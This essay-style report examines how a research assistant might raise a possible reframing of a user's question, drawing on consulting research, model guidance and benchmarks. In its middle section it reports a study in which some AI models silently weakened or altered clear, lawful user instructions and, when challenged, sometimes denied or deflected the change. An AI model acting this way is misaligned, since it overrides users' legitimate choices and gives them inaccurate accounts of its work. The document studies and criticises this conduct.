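In a typical deep research request, the user treats the assistant as an expert. The head teacher has chosen the question and wants information, so the assistant relies on her diagnosis. If she had typed "Parents are unhappy with us. What are we doing wrong?", she would have been asking it to diagnose the problem as a doctor would, which it would do poorly because it can't visit the school or interview anyone. Asking how old her pupils are would keep the assistant in the expert's role, while asking what made her think about phones would begin a joint diagnosis.

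Schein based these models on what he saw in paid consulting work, and few researchers have tested the assumptions behind them.

### Arriving after someone has defined the problem

*Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* (Kilmann and Mitroff, 1979) divides a consulting job into five steps: sensing that something is wrong, defining the problem, deriving solutions, implementing one of them and evaluating the outcome. Kilmann and Mitroff think most consultants probably join when it is time to derive solutions, and some join only to implement one. By then people have committed to a definition and are reluctant to reopen it, which makes Kimball's error of the third kind more likely. This is their judgment as experienced observers, and they give no figures for it.

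Consultants who arrive early enough to define the problem tend to define it in terms of their own specialty. In the same inefficient company, a specialist in group dynamics will see poor relationships, while an industrial engineer will see materials moving badly through the plant. Managers do this too. *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2012) cites a 1958 study in which 83% of sales executives named sales as the most important problem, compared with 29% of other executives.

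*Are You Solving the Right Problems?* (Wedell-Wedellsborg, 2017) gives an example from the children's television channel Nickelodeon. Its new app required children to log in to the household's cable service, and almost all of them gave up there. The team knew a lot about usability, so it ran hundreds of tests on different sign-up steps, but nothing helped. It then looked at how the children felt and found that the request for a password made them afraid of getting into trouble. A short video explaining that they could ask their parents for the password raised the sign-up rate tenfold.

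A deep research agent usually joins at the same late stage as Kilmann and Mitroff's consultants, and it specializes in published material. It will therefore tend to treat the head teacher's problem as one to solve by searching the literature.

Kilmann and Mitroff recommend drafting several definitions of the problem, debating the assumptions behind them and combining their strengths. The people who have the problem should take part, along with those whose commitment the solution will need. They admit that no statistic can identify the right definition and that a simple problem doesn't justify the effort. An assistant could draft five definitions in seconds, which would save much of that effort. But it couldn't replace the debate, because a parent or a teacher might raise something that neither the head teacher nor the assistant had thought of.

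### Helper, leader or colleague

Hunter (1981), in *The Practice of Statistics*, describes a similar choice of roles for statisticians, based on how active the statistician and the client are. A *helper* does what an active client requests and asks few questions. A *leader* takes charge when the client is passive, as when someone hands over complicated data and asks what it means. A *colleague* works on the problem with an equally active client. Hunter accepts that a helper is sometimes all the client needs, but thinks statisticians more often settle for the role because they are short of time. He objects to leading an analysis because the client usually knows far more about the data.

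The statistician as colleague, as Hunter describes the role, resembles Schein's process consultant but contributes more from the start. Schein holds back his own ideas at first. Hunter wants the statistician to ask how the equipment works and what mechanism could explain the results, then describe the problem as she understands it so the client can correct her.

Sometimes one question is enough. Hunter once asked two investigators what their project's objective was, and they realised that they disagreed. He listened while they argued for 45 minutes. They then reached an agreement, told him he had been most helpful and left. *Aspects of statistical consulting not taught by academia* (Kenett and Thyregod, 2006) recounts what seems to be the same meeting and adds that the two no longer needed a statistician.

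Suppose the head teacher asks about exam results and mentions the parents' letters in passing. The roles allow different responses.

| Role | What the role permits | What she would get |
|---|---|---|
| Expert or helper | Answering the question and, at most, mentioning a doubt about it | A report on exam results, with a note that it doesn't cover bullying |
| Doctor or leader | Replacing the question with a better one | A report on bullying that she didn't request |
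| Process consultant or colleague | Examining the question with her and leaving the choice to her | A short conversation about the letters, then a report on the question she chooses |

Kenett and Thyregod reproduce McLachlin's classification, which separates meeting a client's expectations from addressing the client's needs. A consultant who delivers a seminar as promised but does not address the client's core needs has a "clean contract". One who correctly reports that the boss is the real problem has addressed the need but disappointed the client, and the relationship becomes unstable. The report on exam results would be a clean contract. The unrequested report on bullying might be more useful, but the person who asked could reasonably feel that the assistant had ignored her.

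### The slow elevator

The best-known story about changing the problem concerns a large hotel whose guests complained about waiting for the lifts. In Kilmann and Mitroff's version, the manager consulted an engineer, who proposed faster lifts or more of them, both expensive options. Before deciding, the manager described the problem to a consultant with a background in psychology, who suggested that the guests were complaining because they had nothing to do while they waited. The manager put mirrors beside the lifts, and most of the complaints stopped.

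This is a teaching story, not a documented intervention. Kilmann and Mitroff adapted it from a 1960 article by the operations researcher Russell Ackoff, and the details vary between tellings. Benjamin (2020), in *Ackoff’s lift and Rory Sutherland’s fantasy…*, quotes Ackoff's own 1999 version, in which the building is an office block, the engineers declare the problem unsolvable, and a young psychologist in the building's personnel department thinks of the mirrors. The Durango Herald's *What you hate about waiting in line isn't the wait at all* sets the story in 1950s Manhattan. In INFORMS's magazine column *Russ Ackoff’s Parable* (2010), the idea comes from a young analyst whose name is no longer known.

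The story can still help explain why a client would accept a different problem. The manager wanted the complaints to stop, and boredom explained them without implying that the guests had imagined the wait. The engineer's proposals were expensive, so the manager had a reason to keep looking. In Signal v. Noise's retelling, *Defining the problem of elevator waiting times*, the mirrors were also quick and fairly cheap to install. If they had failed, the manager could still have bought a new lift.

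He didn't have to conclude that the engineer was wrong, either. Wedell-Wedellsborg, who sets the story in an office building, points out that a new lift would probably have worked. In his view, reframing is a search for a better problem to solve, not for the "real" one. The owner could also see the problem as too many people wanting the lift at once, and ask the tenants to stagger their lunch breaks.

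The mirrors solved the manager's problem, which was the complaints, but they helped only the guests who were bothered by boredom. A guest who was late for a meeting was still late. Schein would call the guests *ultimate clients*, people whose interests a consultant must consider even if they never meet. The head teacher could likewise send a letter so reassuring that the parents stop writing while the bullying continues.

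Wedell-Wedellsborg also describes a case from American animal shelters, which had long tried to find more people to adopt dogs. Owners hand over about 30% of the dogs that enter shelters, and Lori Weise, who founded a rescue group in Los Angeles, believed that most of these owners were poor, not heartless. Some couldn't pay a new landlord's deposit for the dog, and others had no access to a vet for a $10 rabies shot. In April 2013 her group began working with a shelter where staff asked families whether they would prefer to keep their pet and tried to help those who said yes.

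Weise says that 75% of owners wanted to keep their pets when someone offered help. Her group's average cost per pet fell from $85 to about $60. These are the group's own figures, and they compare the programme only with the group's earlier work. But unlike the mirrors, the programme clearly helped the people who had the original problem as well as the organisation that had to deal with it.

### How well the evidence supports changing the problem

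The largest body of evidence comes from Paul Nutt, who spent two decades studying decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 of them. Executives suggested which decisions to study. For each one, Nutt separately interviewed the person responsible and another participant, wrote up the steps they had taken and revised the account with them. He kept only the cases on which they agreed. He counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it to use and kept using it for two years. About half were not in full use after two years.

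The results varied with how managers had set the direction at the start.

| How managers set the direction | Decisions | Still in use after two years | Still in full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with a ready-made idea | 131 | 56% | 42% |
| Analysed a problem | 92 | 55% | 44% |
| Set an objective | 107 | 70% | 58% |
| Showed colleagues that performance fell short of a norm, and suggested ways to improve it | 26 | 96% | 92% |

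In one case, an Ohio state agency had a growing backlog of benefit appeals. The agency analysed the backlog and decided to handle similar claims in groups, but the backlog grew until a claim took a year. The director eventually stumbled on a loophole that had made it easier to qualify for benefits, and the legislature closed it. The agency had studied how it processed claims without finding out why there were so many.

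Nutt thinks this happens because naming a problem limits the search to that problem and makes people defensive, since they expect to be blamed. An objective such as lowering costs leaves them free to look anywhere. *Framing Strategic Decisions* (Nutt, 1998), an earlier analysis of 352 strategic decisions, similarly found that managers were less successful when they framed the choice as an action to take, roughly as the head teacher did.

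Nutt's measure of success limits what these figures can show. He counted a merger as a success if the companies completed it, so a firm that sensibly dropped a bad idea counted as a failure. The measure isn't arbitrary, since Nutt reports that the more valuable decisions tended to be used more. A more serious problem is that managers chose their own tactics. They may set objectives when colleagues already agree and there is plenty of time, and those conditions could explain the better results. The result for the most successful tactic is also based on only 26 cases.

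Wedell-Wedellsborg surveyed 106 senior executives from 91 companies in 17 countries about problem diagnosis. He reports that 85% agreed their organisations were bad at it and 87% agreed that this was costly. These are opinions, and it is easy to agree that one's colleagues rush into solutions. The survey suggests that executives recognise the complaint, but it can't show how often they solve the wrong problem or whether reframing would help.

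Research on teams gives some reason to doubt that a group of people with different backgrounds will define a problem better. Baer and colleagues argue that such teams tend to discuss what everyone knows and leave out what only one member knows. Members may also use the same word for different things. Those with the most at stake push for a solution early, and because every solution implies a definition of the problem, the team may adopt a definition it never discussed. They propose a structured process to prevent this, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't include a test of it.

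*The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity* (Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel, 2018) describes a controlled experiment with more encouraging results. Student teams worked on a real-world problem, and those that spent time defining it produced more original ideas, with less conflict and more satisfaction. But an original idea can still address the wrong problem, and the students were working on an assigned exercise rather than a worry of their own, as a client would be. Neither this experiment nor Nutt's work compares clients whose consultants challenged the question with clients whose consultants only answered it.

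### Reasons to distrust a bigger problem

When a consultant finds a deeper problem, it usually means more paid work for the consultant. Schein jokes that clients who relapse keep consultants employed. Kilmann and Mitroff conclude that complex problems call for several consultants from different fields, which may be true but also benefits consultants. Kenett and Thyregod describe the worst case as a consultant who sells whatever is in the toolkit, and they repeat McLachlin's warning about letting the same consultant determine what a client needs and supply it. They say this arrangement is common in statistics.

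Consultants can also do unnecessary work without any thought of a fee. In *Type IV Errors*, the statistician Stallings recalls a client who was comparing tumours in mice with healthy and weak immune systems. Stallings spent a lot of time researching models of tumour growth before he realised that the client only wanted to know whether the groups differed, which simple tests on particular days answered.

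Fees can also discourage a consultant from challenging the client. Nutt observes that consultants who depend on repeat business pay close attention to what clients say they want and avoid criticising it, even when the clients need something else.

The client may also have good but unstated reasons for asking the original question, like Easterbrook's customer who insisted on Java. The head teacher may already have answered the parents, or know something about one child that she can't share. Schein's managers looked like a team in trouble, but their company was growing rapidly and they had an excellent record of decisions. Kenett and Thyregod warn that a client may have less innocent reasons, such as wanting a consultant to cover up a blunder or settle an internal dispute. In either case, an outsider who insists on a new problem could be interfering in something he doesn't understand.

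Some of these incentives also apply to AI assistants. The company that runs an assistant may earn more from a larger task if customers pay by usage, but under a flat subscription the larger task adds to its costs. The incentive to enlarge problems therefore depends on the pricing. This is an inference from how customers are charged, not a finding about how any assistant behaves.

The incentive to go along with the user is probably stronger for a research assistant than for a consultant. Companies want users to come back, and Su and Cardie suspect that training already rewards answering more than expressing doubt. McLachlin's warning also applies to the assistant, since the same system can propose a new question, research it and write the report.

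A consultant may have to choose between the client's question and a better one because each could take weeks. An assistant can often answer the client's question and outline the better one with little extra work, so it has less reason to overrule the client. It could still broaden the problem too far by adding sections on bullying, staff morale and school communications to the head teacher's report on exam results. She would then have more to read before she could answer the parents.

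## How an assistant should raise a reframing

The head teacher decides which question the assistant researches, because she has to answer the parents and will still be dealing with them next year if the answer goes badly. The assistant may suspect that exam results have little to do with her problem, but that doesn't entitle it to research something else. It still has to decide whether and how to mention the suspicion.

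### The case for answering the question as asked

Programmers call a misframed request an *XY problem*. Someone wants to achieve X, decides Y is the way to do it, gets stuck and asks only about Y. In the usual example, a programmer asks how to get the last three characters of a file name. He wants the file type, such as "pdf", but his method will fail on a file ending in "jpeg". On technical forums, people who suspect an XY problem often ask some version of "What are you really trying to do?"

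That reply helps this programmer, but it often annoys people who had good reasons for their question. They may be maintaining an old system they can't redesign, or they may have already tried the obvious alternative. Some can't describe the project because it belongs to their employer. Others left out the purpose because forums ask people to reduce a question to the smallest example that shows the fault. The reply takes ten seconds to write, but the person who asked then has to justify the question to strangers before getting any help.

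An assistant that second-guesses the head teacher invites the same complaint. She knows her school, her governors and what she has already told the parents. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), a paper on framing choices in quantitative work, argues that non-specialists know what is at stake for them in ways that any expert's frame may miss. She may have already dealt with the bullying and now be preparing for a governors' meeting about results. If so, asking "Are you sure this is about exams?" would be mistaken and faintly insulting, because it implies that she hasn't thought about her own job.

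An assistant's habits also affect far more people than a consultant's do. A consultant who thinks every school problem is about wellbeing will give a few schools odd advice, but a popular assistant with the same leaning could push thousands of head teachers in one direction. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, gives a related reason for having models follow instructions: if models chose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Choosing a research question is a smaller matter, but it raises a similar worry about scale.

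### The case for speaking up

The head teacher chose to ask about exam results partly because she assumed that was what the research measured. People outside a field often can't tell which questions it could answer. *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe* (Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis, 2025) cites a 1979 paper by Miyake and Norman, which argued that people need to know something about a topic before they can think of an appropriate question about it. The assistant can respect her choice and still give her information she would have wanted when she made it.

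An assistant shapes the question even when it stays silent about the framing. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* points out that non-specialists bear the consequences of framing decisions they didn't make and couldn't have audited.

The argument from autonomy is therefore a strong reason not to replace her question, but a much weaker reason not to mention another one, since she can ignore it. The annoyance on forums seems to come mostly from people withholding the answer until the asker explains themselves, and an assistant can avoid that by starting work on the original question first. A suggestion that delays nothing burdens her much less than a question that holds up the work, so by the earlier rule for asking, it is worth making on weaker evidence.

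An assistant needs some evidence before it suggests a different question. If a user asks only "does banning phones raise exam results?", the assistant has no particular reason to think of bullying. If it guesses every time, it will usually be wrong, and the user will learn to skip its suggestions. At most, it should ask an open question about what led to the request. From here on, suppose the user also wrote that several parents have told her their children come home upset, and that she has to reply by Friday.

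### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, takes roughly this position. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions. Another value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

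These two values can conflict, since a model that looks for the intention behind a request may infer one the user doesn't have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on this problem. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, which is where they most need its abilities. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or an overlooked consequence, and raise it when appropriate. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may expect the user to reconsider, but it must not act as though they have already changed their mind.

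By that standard, the assistant may tell the head teacher that a report on exam results might not help with the letters, but it may not research bullying instead on the assumption that she would agree if she thought about it.

The phrase "when appropriate" is vague. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

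In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goal behind them. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. If Claude disagrees with the fix a user wants, it can object but should then do it the user's way. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue, but an assistant following either would treat the head teacher's request in much the same way.

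Models don't always behave as these documents ask. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful instructions from business settings, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. A model passed if it wrote what the user requested or clearly separated its suggested changes from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instruction in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. The two Claude models did this most often in legal work, at 71%, compared with 20% for the other models.

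Some of those changes may have been improvements that a careful lawyer would also have suggested, but the user couldn't accept or reject a change without knowing about it. These were drafting tasks. A wholesale switch would be easier to spot in research, since the head teacher would notice if a report on bullying never mentioned exams. She would be less likely to notice if the assistant had quietly widened "results" to include wellbeing.

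### How experts respond to non-experts' questions

Most of what is known about raising a reframing well comes from people who answer questions for a living. Freeman and colleagues studied 26 of them, including 11 healthcare professionals, four lawyers, four librarians, an electrician, a hotel concierge and a receptionist at a veterinary clinic. Each kept a diary of difficult questions from the public and then discussed them in an hour-long interview. The researchers found three strategies, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to the head teacher.

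| Strategy | When experts use it | Example from the interviews | Version for the head teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom in | The question is too broad | Asked for the best restaurant in Las Vegas, a concierge asks what kind of food the guest likes | "How old are your pupils?" |
| Zoom out | The question is too narrow or rests on a mistaken assumption | Asked by a prisoner whether he would win a new trial, a lawyer asks whether he is willing to take the risk, since a new trial may bring a longer sentence | "A ban is one of several things schools have tried." |
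| Reframe | The question hides the need behind it | Asked "Is it time to euthanize my pet?", a receptionist asks why the owner thinks so | "What are the parents' letters about?" |

The receptionist's question sometimes uncovered an illness that medicine or surgery could treat. In another case, a patient whose blood sugar had risen asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse thought of several possible worries, including needles, side effects and cost, each needing a different reply. She asked, and learned that the patient was worried about no longer qualifying for a weight-loss drug, so they talked about weight instead.

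Experts sometimes combined the strategies, and the order mattered. A beauty shop employee who hears "How do I get good skin?" first finds out what the customer dislikes about their skin. If the answer is sun spots, he can ask whether they want to fade the spots over time or cover them immediately, which would have made no sense as a first question.

A travel agent's clients were reluctant to state a budget, so instead of asking, she described a cheaper destination and a luxury one and watched how they reacted. The head teacher may not want to discuss the letters with an assistant either. If the assistant offers her a second question, she can accept or refuse it without explaining anything.

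Experts also gave their reasons, so people could decide for themselves. A couple in their sixties asked a financial planner whether they could retire by 70. She explained that they would need to work until 73 if they kept their current spending and tolerance for risk, which showed them what they could change.

Freeman and colleagues interviewed only the experts and did not ask the patients or customers whether they had felt helped or patronised. They recruited people who could describe a good strategy and let them pick their own examples, so failures are probably missing. The experts also attributed their success to rapport, which a research assistant may have only a sentence or two to build. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) builds on the three strategies to study how language models could seek more context when people ask about their health.

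Data scientists describe similar conversations with clients in *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling* (2021), where one says that "There's always a question under the question". Another asks clients to lay out the table they would like to see at the end of the project. An assistant could similarly ask the head teacher which sentence in her letter the research should support. She would probably notice that she had no sentence about exam results in mind.

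### Whether language models find better questions

A language model may raise an alternative politely and still suggest a poor one. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether working with a model helps designers find better ways to see a problem.

The researchers recruited 456 people with design experience and kept 280 after removing those who failed attention checks, rushed the task or had access to the model but didn't use it. Each participant received one of three problems. In one, office workers valued eating lunch together, but their group had grown too large for anyone to find a restaurant that suited everyone. Participants had to restate their problem in a fixed form: if we approach this problem as if it were that one, the solution could be this. One restatement treated choosing a restaurant as a game in which employees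 earned points for joining outings and voting on future ones.

Chance decided how each person worked. The model was GPT-4o, in August 2024.

| Approach | What the designer did | Designers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Worked alone | 62 | 23 minutes |
| Direct | Built on restatements written by the model | 72 | 22 minutes |
| Structured | Went through a nine-step reframing method, with the model supplying material at each step | 88 | 28 minutes |
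| Free-form | Chatted with the model in any way they liked | 58 | 21 minutes |

Fifteen participants with a good understanding of reframing then rated the restatements for novelty and usefulness, without knowing how each designer had worked. Their ratings did not differ significantly between designers who had used the model and those who hadn't, or among the four approaches. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

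Designers still found the model fairly helpful, rating it 61 to 65 out of 100 on a standard scale of support for creative work. But 93 of the 218 who used it reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. One felt that the model "just can't really grasp the 'why' of it all" and wouldn't have realised that the lunches needed to stay casual.

The study also compared novices with experts, defined as those who correctly answered at least three of five quiz questions about reframing. Among designers who used the model, the experts' restatements scored 12.5% higher for novelty than the novices'. The experts also felt more in control of the process, especially with the structured approach, where the difference was about 16%. Shin and colleagues conclude that using a model widens the gap between more and less competent designers. They suspect novices accept its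 suggestions too readily.

That conclusion is weaker than the main result. Only 18 experts worked alone, so the study could easily have missed a similar gap in that group. Finding a significant gap in one group but not in another also doesn't show that the gaps differ. The summary's statement that inexperienced designers felt less agency compares them with experts who used the model. Overall, designers who used the model did not feel significantly less agency or ownership than designers who worked alone.

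GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may well do better, so the result shouldn't discourage anyone from testing them. The task was also different. The designers wanted something original for someone else's problem, while the head teacher needs a relevant question, even an unoriginal one like "do phone bans reduce bullying?" The designers also had a full description of the problem from the start, whereas the assistant's difficulty is finding out what the parents want.

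The finding about novices, if it holds up, is more worrying for research requests. The head teacher isn't an expert in education research, so she could accept a weak alternative because the assistant sounded sure of it, and replace her own misframed question with another one. This is another reason for the assistant to present the alternative as a guess and explain it well enough for her to disagree.

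### The procedure

An assistant that suspects a misframed request can raise it in five steps.

1. **Answer the question asked, or commit to answering it.** She then doesn't have to defend her question to get a report, and if the guess is wrong, she has lost only the time it took to read it.
2. **Name the suspected concern as a guess.** She knows whether it is right and the assistant doesn't. Words such as "really" and "actually" are best left out, because they suggest that her stated question wasn't sincere.
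3. **Say what prompted the guess.** If the assistant mentions the parents' letters, she can correct it quickly ("those are about the buses"). If it can't point to anything she wrote or attached, it probably shouldn't make the suggestion.
4. **Offer one alternative question, with its cost.** A list of five leaves her to do the choosing that she came for help with. The cost could be more time, or less depth on the original question.
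5. **Leave the choice to her, and say what happens if she doesn't reply.** The original question should go ahead.

A poor version breaks all five:

> I don't think exam results are your real problem. Before I begin, can you explain what you're trying to achieve? You may want to consider bullying, pupil wellbeing, online safety, parental engagement or staff workload instead.

It may even be right about the exam results. But the head teacher has a deadline, and she now has to justify herself and choose among five topics before any work begins. A better version would be:

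> I've started on phone bans and exam results. You mentioned that parents have written about children coming home upset. I may be wrong, but I'd guess your reply has to say what the school will do about that, and exam results might not help. I could also look at whether phone bans reduce bullying and distress, which would add about ten minutes. Unless you'd like that, I'll cover only exam results.

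The suggestion takes perhaps twenty seconds to read. It gives her a reason to doubt her question without telling her it was a bad one, and she can answer with a single word. The wording combines the companies' guidance, the experts' habits and the complaints from forums. It would be easy to test on real users by giving half of them the suggestion and half only the report.

The suggestion could be wrong even if she says yes to it. If the letters are about children upset that the school is already confiscating phones, she might still agree to the second question out of politeness or haste. Mentioning the letters makes this less likely because it reminds her what they said.

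### Before the research starts

The best time to raise a reframing is before the research starts. If the product shows a plan, the suggestion should go above it, and the plan can state what it leaves out. A line like "Not included: effects on bullying or distress" takes no extra work, and a user who skipped the suggestion might still notice it.

If the research starts by itself after a countdown, it should start on the original question.

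### Midway through

Sometimes the evidence shows that the question was wrong. The assistant might discover that a new national rule requires every school to ban phones from September, so the head teacher no longer has a choice. It might also find that nobody can answer the question as she asked it, perhaps because every school that banned phones changed its timetable in the same year. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* counts recognising such questions as useful knowledge in itself.

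If many of the schools in the studies had introduced bans because of bullying, that would be weaker evidence. It concerns other schools, so it makes the guess about hers only slightly more likely. Together with the letters, it might be enough to justify mentioning the guess.

The assistant should report what it found before it proposes anything, and tell her what a change would cost now that the work is under way:

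> From September, a national rule will require all schools to keep phones locked away during the day, which may change your question. I can finish the report on exam results in about five minutes, or spend about fifteen looking at how schools have enforced a ban and what they told parents. I'll finish the exam results unless you tell me otherwise.

The assistant shouldn't switch questions on its own, even when the new one looks obviously better. The person who asked may already know about the rule and want the exam figures to explain it to sceptical staff. The assistant also shouldn't treat the time already spent as a reason to continue. If she changes the question, half a report on exam results isn't useful to her just because it's already written.

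### In the final report

The assistant should state in the report's first lines which question it answered and which it didn't. The head teacher may have missed the earlier message, and may forward the report to someone who never saw that message.

> You asked whether banning phones raises exam results, and this report answers that question. I did not research whether a ban would reduce bullying or distress, which may matter more for your reply to the parents. In the last paragraph, I suggest how to word that question if you want it answered.

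If the report covers both questions, it should give each a separate conclusion. A combined conclusion that phone bans "have modest benefits for pupils" could rest entirely on exam marks, and a parent who read it in her letter would assume it referred to bullying. Separate conclusions are also close to AlShikh's standard for workplace drafts, in which users get what they requested and can recognize any suggestions as such.

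The question the head teacher asked should normally come first and get most of the space. If she chose the alternative instead, the opening should say so, or governors who expected a report on exam results will think that she or the assistant misunderstood them.

### When the user can't be reached

If nobody is available to respond, as when a user starts the research at night or a program sends the request unattended, the assistant should answer the original question in full. If it has good evidence of another concern, it can spend a small part of its effort on that, perhaps a tenth, and put the result in a short labelled section at the end.

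Raising a reframing differs from handling an ambiguous word. According to Mowshowitz, a model following the Spec should, where possible, cover the different meanings of an ambiguous question. Two readings of "ban" may deserve equal space because she could have meant either. She did not ask about bullying, so that section is a courtesy and should stay short.

The assistant also has to consider who will read its guess. It may know about the parents' letters from an earlier conversation or an attached file, and a letter might name a child. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the updated Spec's new guidance on using such context includes not overriding the details of the request and not revealing private information. If the report is likely to circulate, the assistant should put the suggestion in the accompanying message, where only she will see it.

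### When the user declines

If the head teacher says no, the assistant should research exam results as thoroughly as it would have without the suggestion. It shouldn't ask why, because she may have a reason she can't share, or she may just be tired of the subject.

The report should keep one plain sentence about scope, because other readers need it. Saying more starts to look like an attempt to win the argument. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' overrides over four turns, the models admitted in 75% of cases that they had substituted their own judgment. In 20%, they deflected, denied the change or kept their caveats. A research report could similarly accept her decision but still end every section with a reminder about bullying.

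The assistant should raise the matter again only if it learns something new that she would want to know. If it opens the letters to check a date and finds that a parent has described a threat to a child, it should tell her immediately, whatever she decided about the research. Otherwise it should leave the subject alone until she brings it up. If she comes back on Thursday evening and asks whether phone bans reduce bullying, the assistant should start work on that question without reminding her that it had offered.

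## Judging whether a report answered the right question

The head teacher's report on phone bans and exam results would do well in most published tests of research agents. A grader usually scores a report against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "compares schools with and without a ban". Somebody writes the criteria by reading the request and deciding what a good answer would contain. Her request doesn't mention bullying, so the criteria probably won't either.

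Taking the criteria from another source doesn't solve this. One of the benchmarks Wen and colleagues used was ResearchQA. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its rubrics combine facts from published review articles, a model's own knowledge and checks on citations. Review articles cover what specialists consider important about a subject, which may have little to do with why a particular person asked.

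Some rubrics could penalise a good reframing of the question. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants scored reports on 70 management problems, giving 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria, including relevance. A report scores 0 for relevance if it "largely answered a different question or padded with off-topic material", and a zero on any criterion reduces the main overall score to zero.

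That penalty makes sense when an agent replaces the client's question without permission, but a grader might also count a short, labelled section on bullying as padding. The deliberate traps in the tasks, such as inconsistent units and footnotes that contradict the text, are errors in the data, and the scoring doesn't test whether the client asked the right question.

### ResearchRubrics and unstated needs

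*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses reports on more than what the request explicitly asks for. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, and about 39% are *implicit*, meaning they cover points that a well-informed person would expect even though the request doesn't mention them. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment might also cover side effects or costs.

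The team tested three research products from 2025. Google's scored highest at 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's at 66.4% and Perplexity's at 56.6%. Implicit criteria made up 45% to 49% of the failures in an average task, more than any other category. But that isn't far above the 39% that would result if the products failed every kind of criterion equally often.

Implicit criteria could help the head teacher a little. An expert might expect any report on phone bans to mention pupils' wellbeing, and a paragraph about that could make her rethink her question. But these criteria describe what any informed reader would want, so the same rubric would apply whether a head teacher had received angry letters or her school had just had a bad year of exams.

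The experts also removed much of the vagueness from the requests. In the paper's example, a misspelled request to say whether social media is good or bad for us becomes detailed instructions for structuring the argument. The finished requests average 88 words. Even the 17 that the team labelled most exploratory, meaning that they leave several key factors open, average 130 words. The test also allows only one exchange, so an agent that asks a question never gets a reply.

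### How much vagueness survives in DRACO

In *DRACO*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Perplexity, sampled 1,000 difficult requests that people had made to the company's research product in September and October 2025. They treated a request as difficult if the user had given an answer a thumbs-down or reacted badly afterwards. Some of those users may have received a good answer to the wrong question, so the sample could have revealed misframed requests.

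A language model then rewrote the requests. It first removed personal information and resolved ambiguities, and nobody on the team saw the original wording. It was then prompted to add a likely professional role, a format, sources, dates, comparisons and regions where these seemed useful.

| Request after the first rewrite | What the second stage added |
|---|---|
| Compare three medium-format cameras | The user is a professional photographer moving into commercial fashion work in New York and wants costs over three years |
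| Tax-efficient investing with an irregular freelance income | The user is a 42-year-old graphic designer in Toronto who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars and has children aged 8 and 11 |
| Define an independent director under NASDAQ rules | Almost nothing |

A final filter removed requests if experts would be unlikely to agree on what a good answer looks like. Its instructions give "What's the best programming language for beginners?" as an example of a request to remove, partly because the answer depends on the person's goals. The filter therefore tends to exclude the requests whose answers depend most on why the person is asking.

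Very little of the original vagueness seems to survive in the 100 finished tasks. The rewriting protects users' privacy and makes grading more consistent, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have over-specified the tasks, and they suggest testing clarifying questions in future.

In February 2026, Perplexity's own product came first with 70.5%, ahead of Google's with 59.0% and OpenAI's with 52.1%. These scores measure how well each product answered the rewritten requests, but not whether the people who gave the thumbs-down would have been happier with those answers.

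### Three ways to test for the failure

One design is to score the report against the user's full need. UNDERSPEC-DR does this for missing details, and the same approach would work for a misframed request. Ordinary grading uses only criteria written for the request. The report on exam results might score 0.9 on those criteria but 0.1 on criteria written for the need behind the request.

Test cases in which the user asks the wrong question are harder to build than cases in which the question lacks a detail. To hide a detail, a test builder can delete a phrase from a good question, and the original question supplies the need and the criteria. Feng and colleagues shortened the requests in IDRBench in a similar way, but kept each one's topic and core objective. Deleting words can't turn "do phone bans reduce bullying?" into "do phone bans raise exam results?" For a case like that, the builder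 has to invent the need, a plausible but mistaken idea of how to meet it, and a background that makes both believable, and then write new criteria. This probably explains why tests of missing details are much more common.

A second design uses a simulated user who holds the hidden purpose, so the test can credit the agent for a good question or suggestion. Drift-Bench++ takes a step toward this design by including users with false beliefs. But a simulated user usually has a complete description of its purpose and can state it as soon as the agent asks. The head teacher, by contrast, might answer "better results", because she believes she needs them. A more realistic simulated user would start with her mistaken belief and change it only when the agent gave her a reason to.

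The third design is to ask real users after they have acted on the report. A week after replying to the parents, the head teacher could say which findings she used in her letter and what she had to look up elsewhere. This comes closest to measuring whether the report helped, but it is slow, and the parents' reaction may depend on many other things. She may also be satisfied with a poor report because she doesn't know better evidence existed. A randomised trial of reframing suggestions would reduce this problem if it compared how users' decisions turned out.

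### A test with controls

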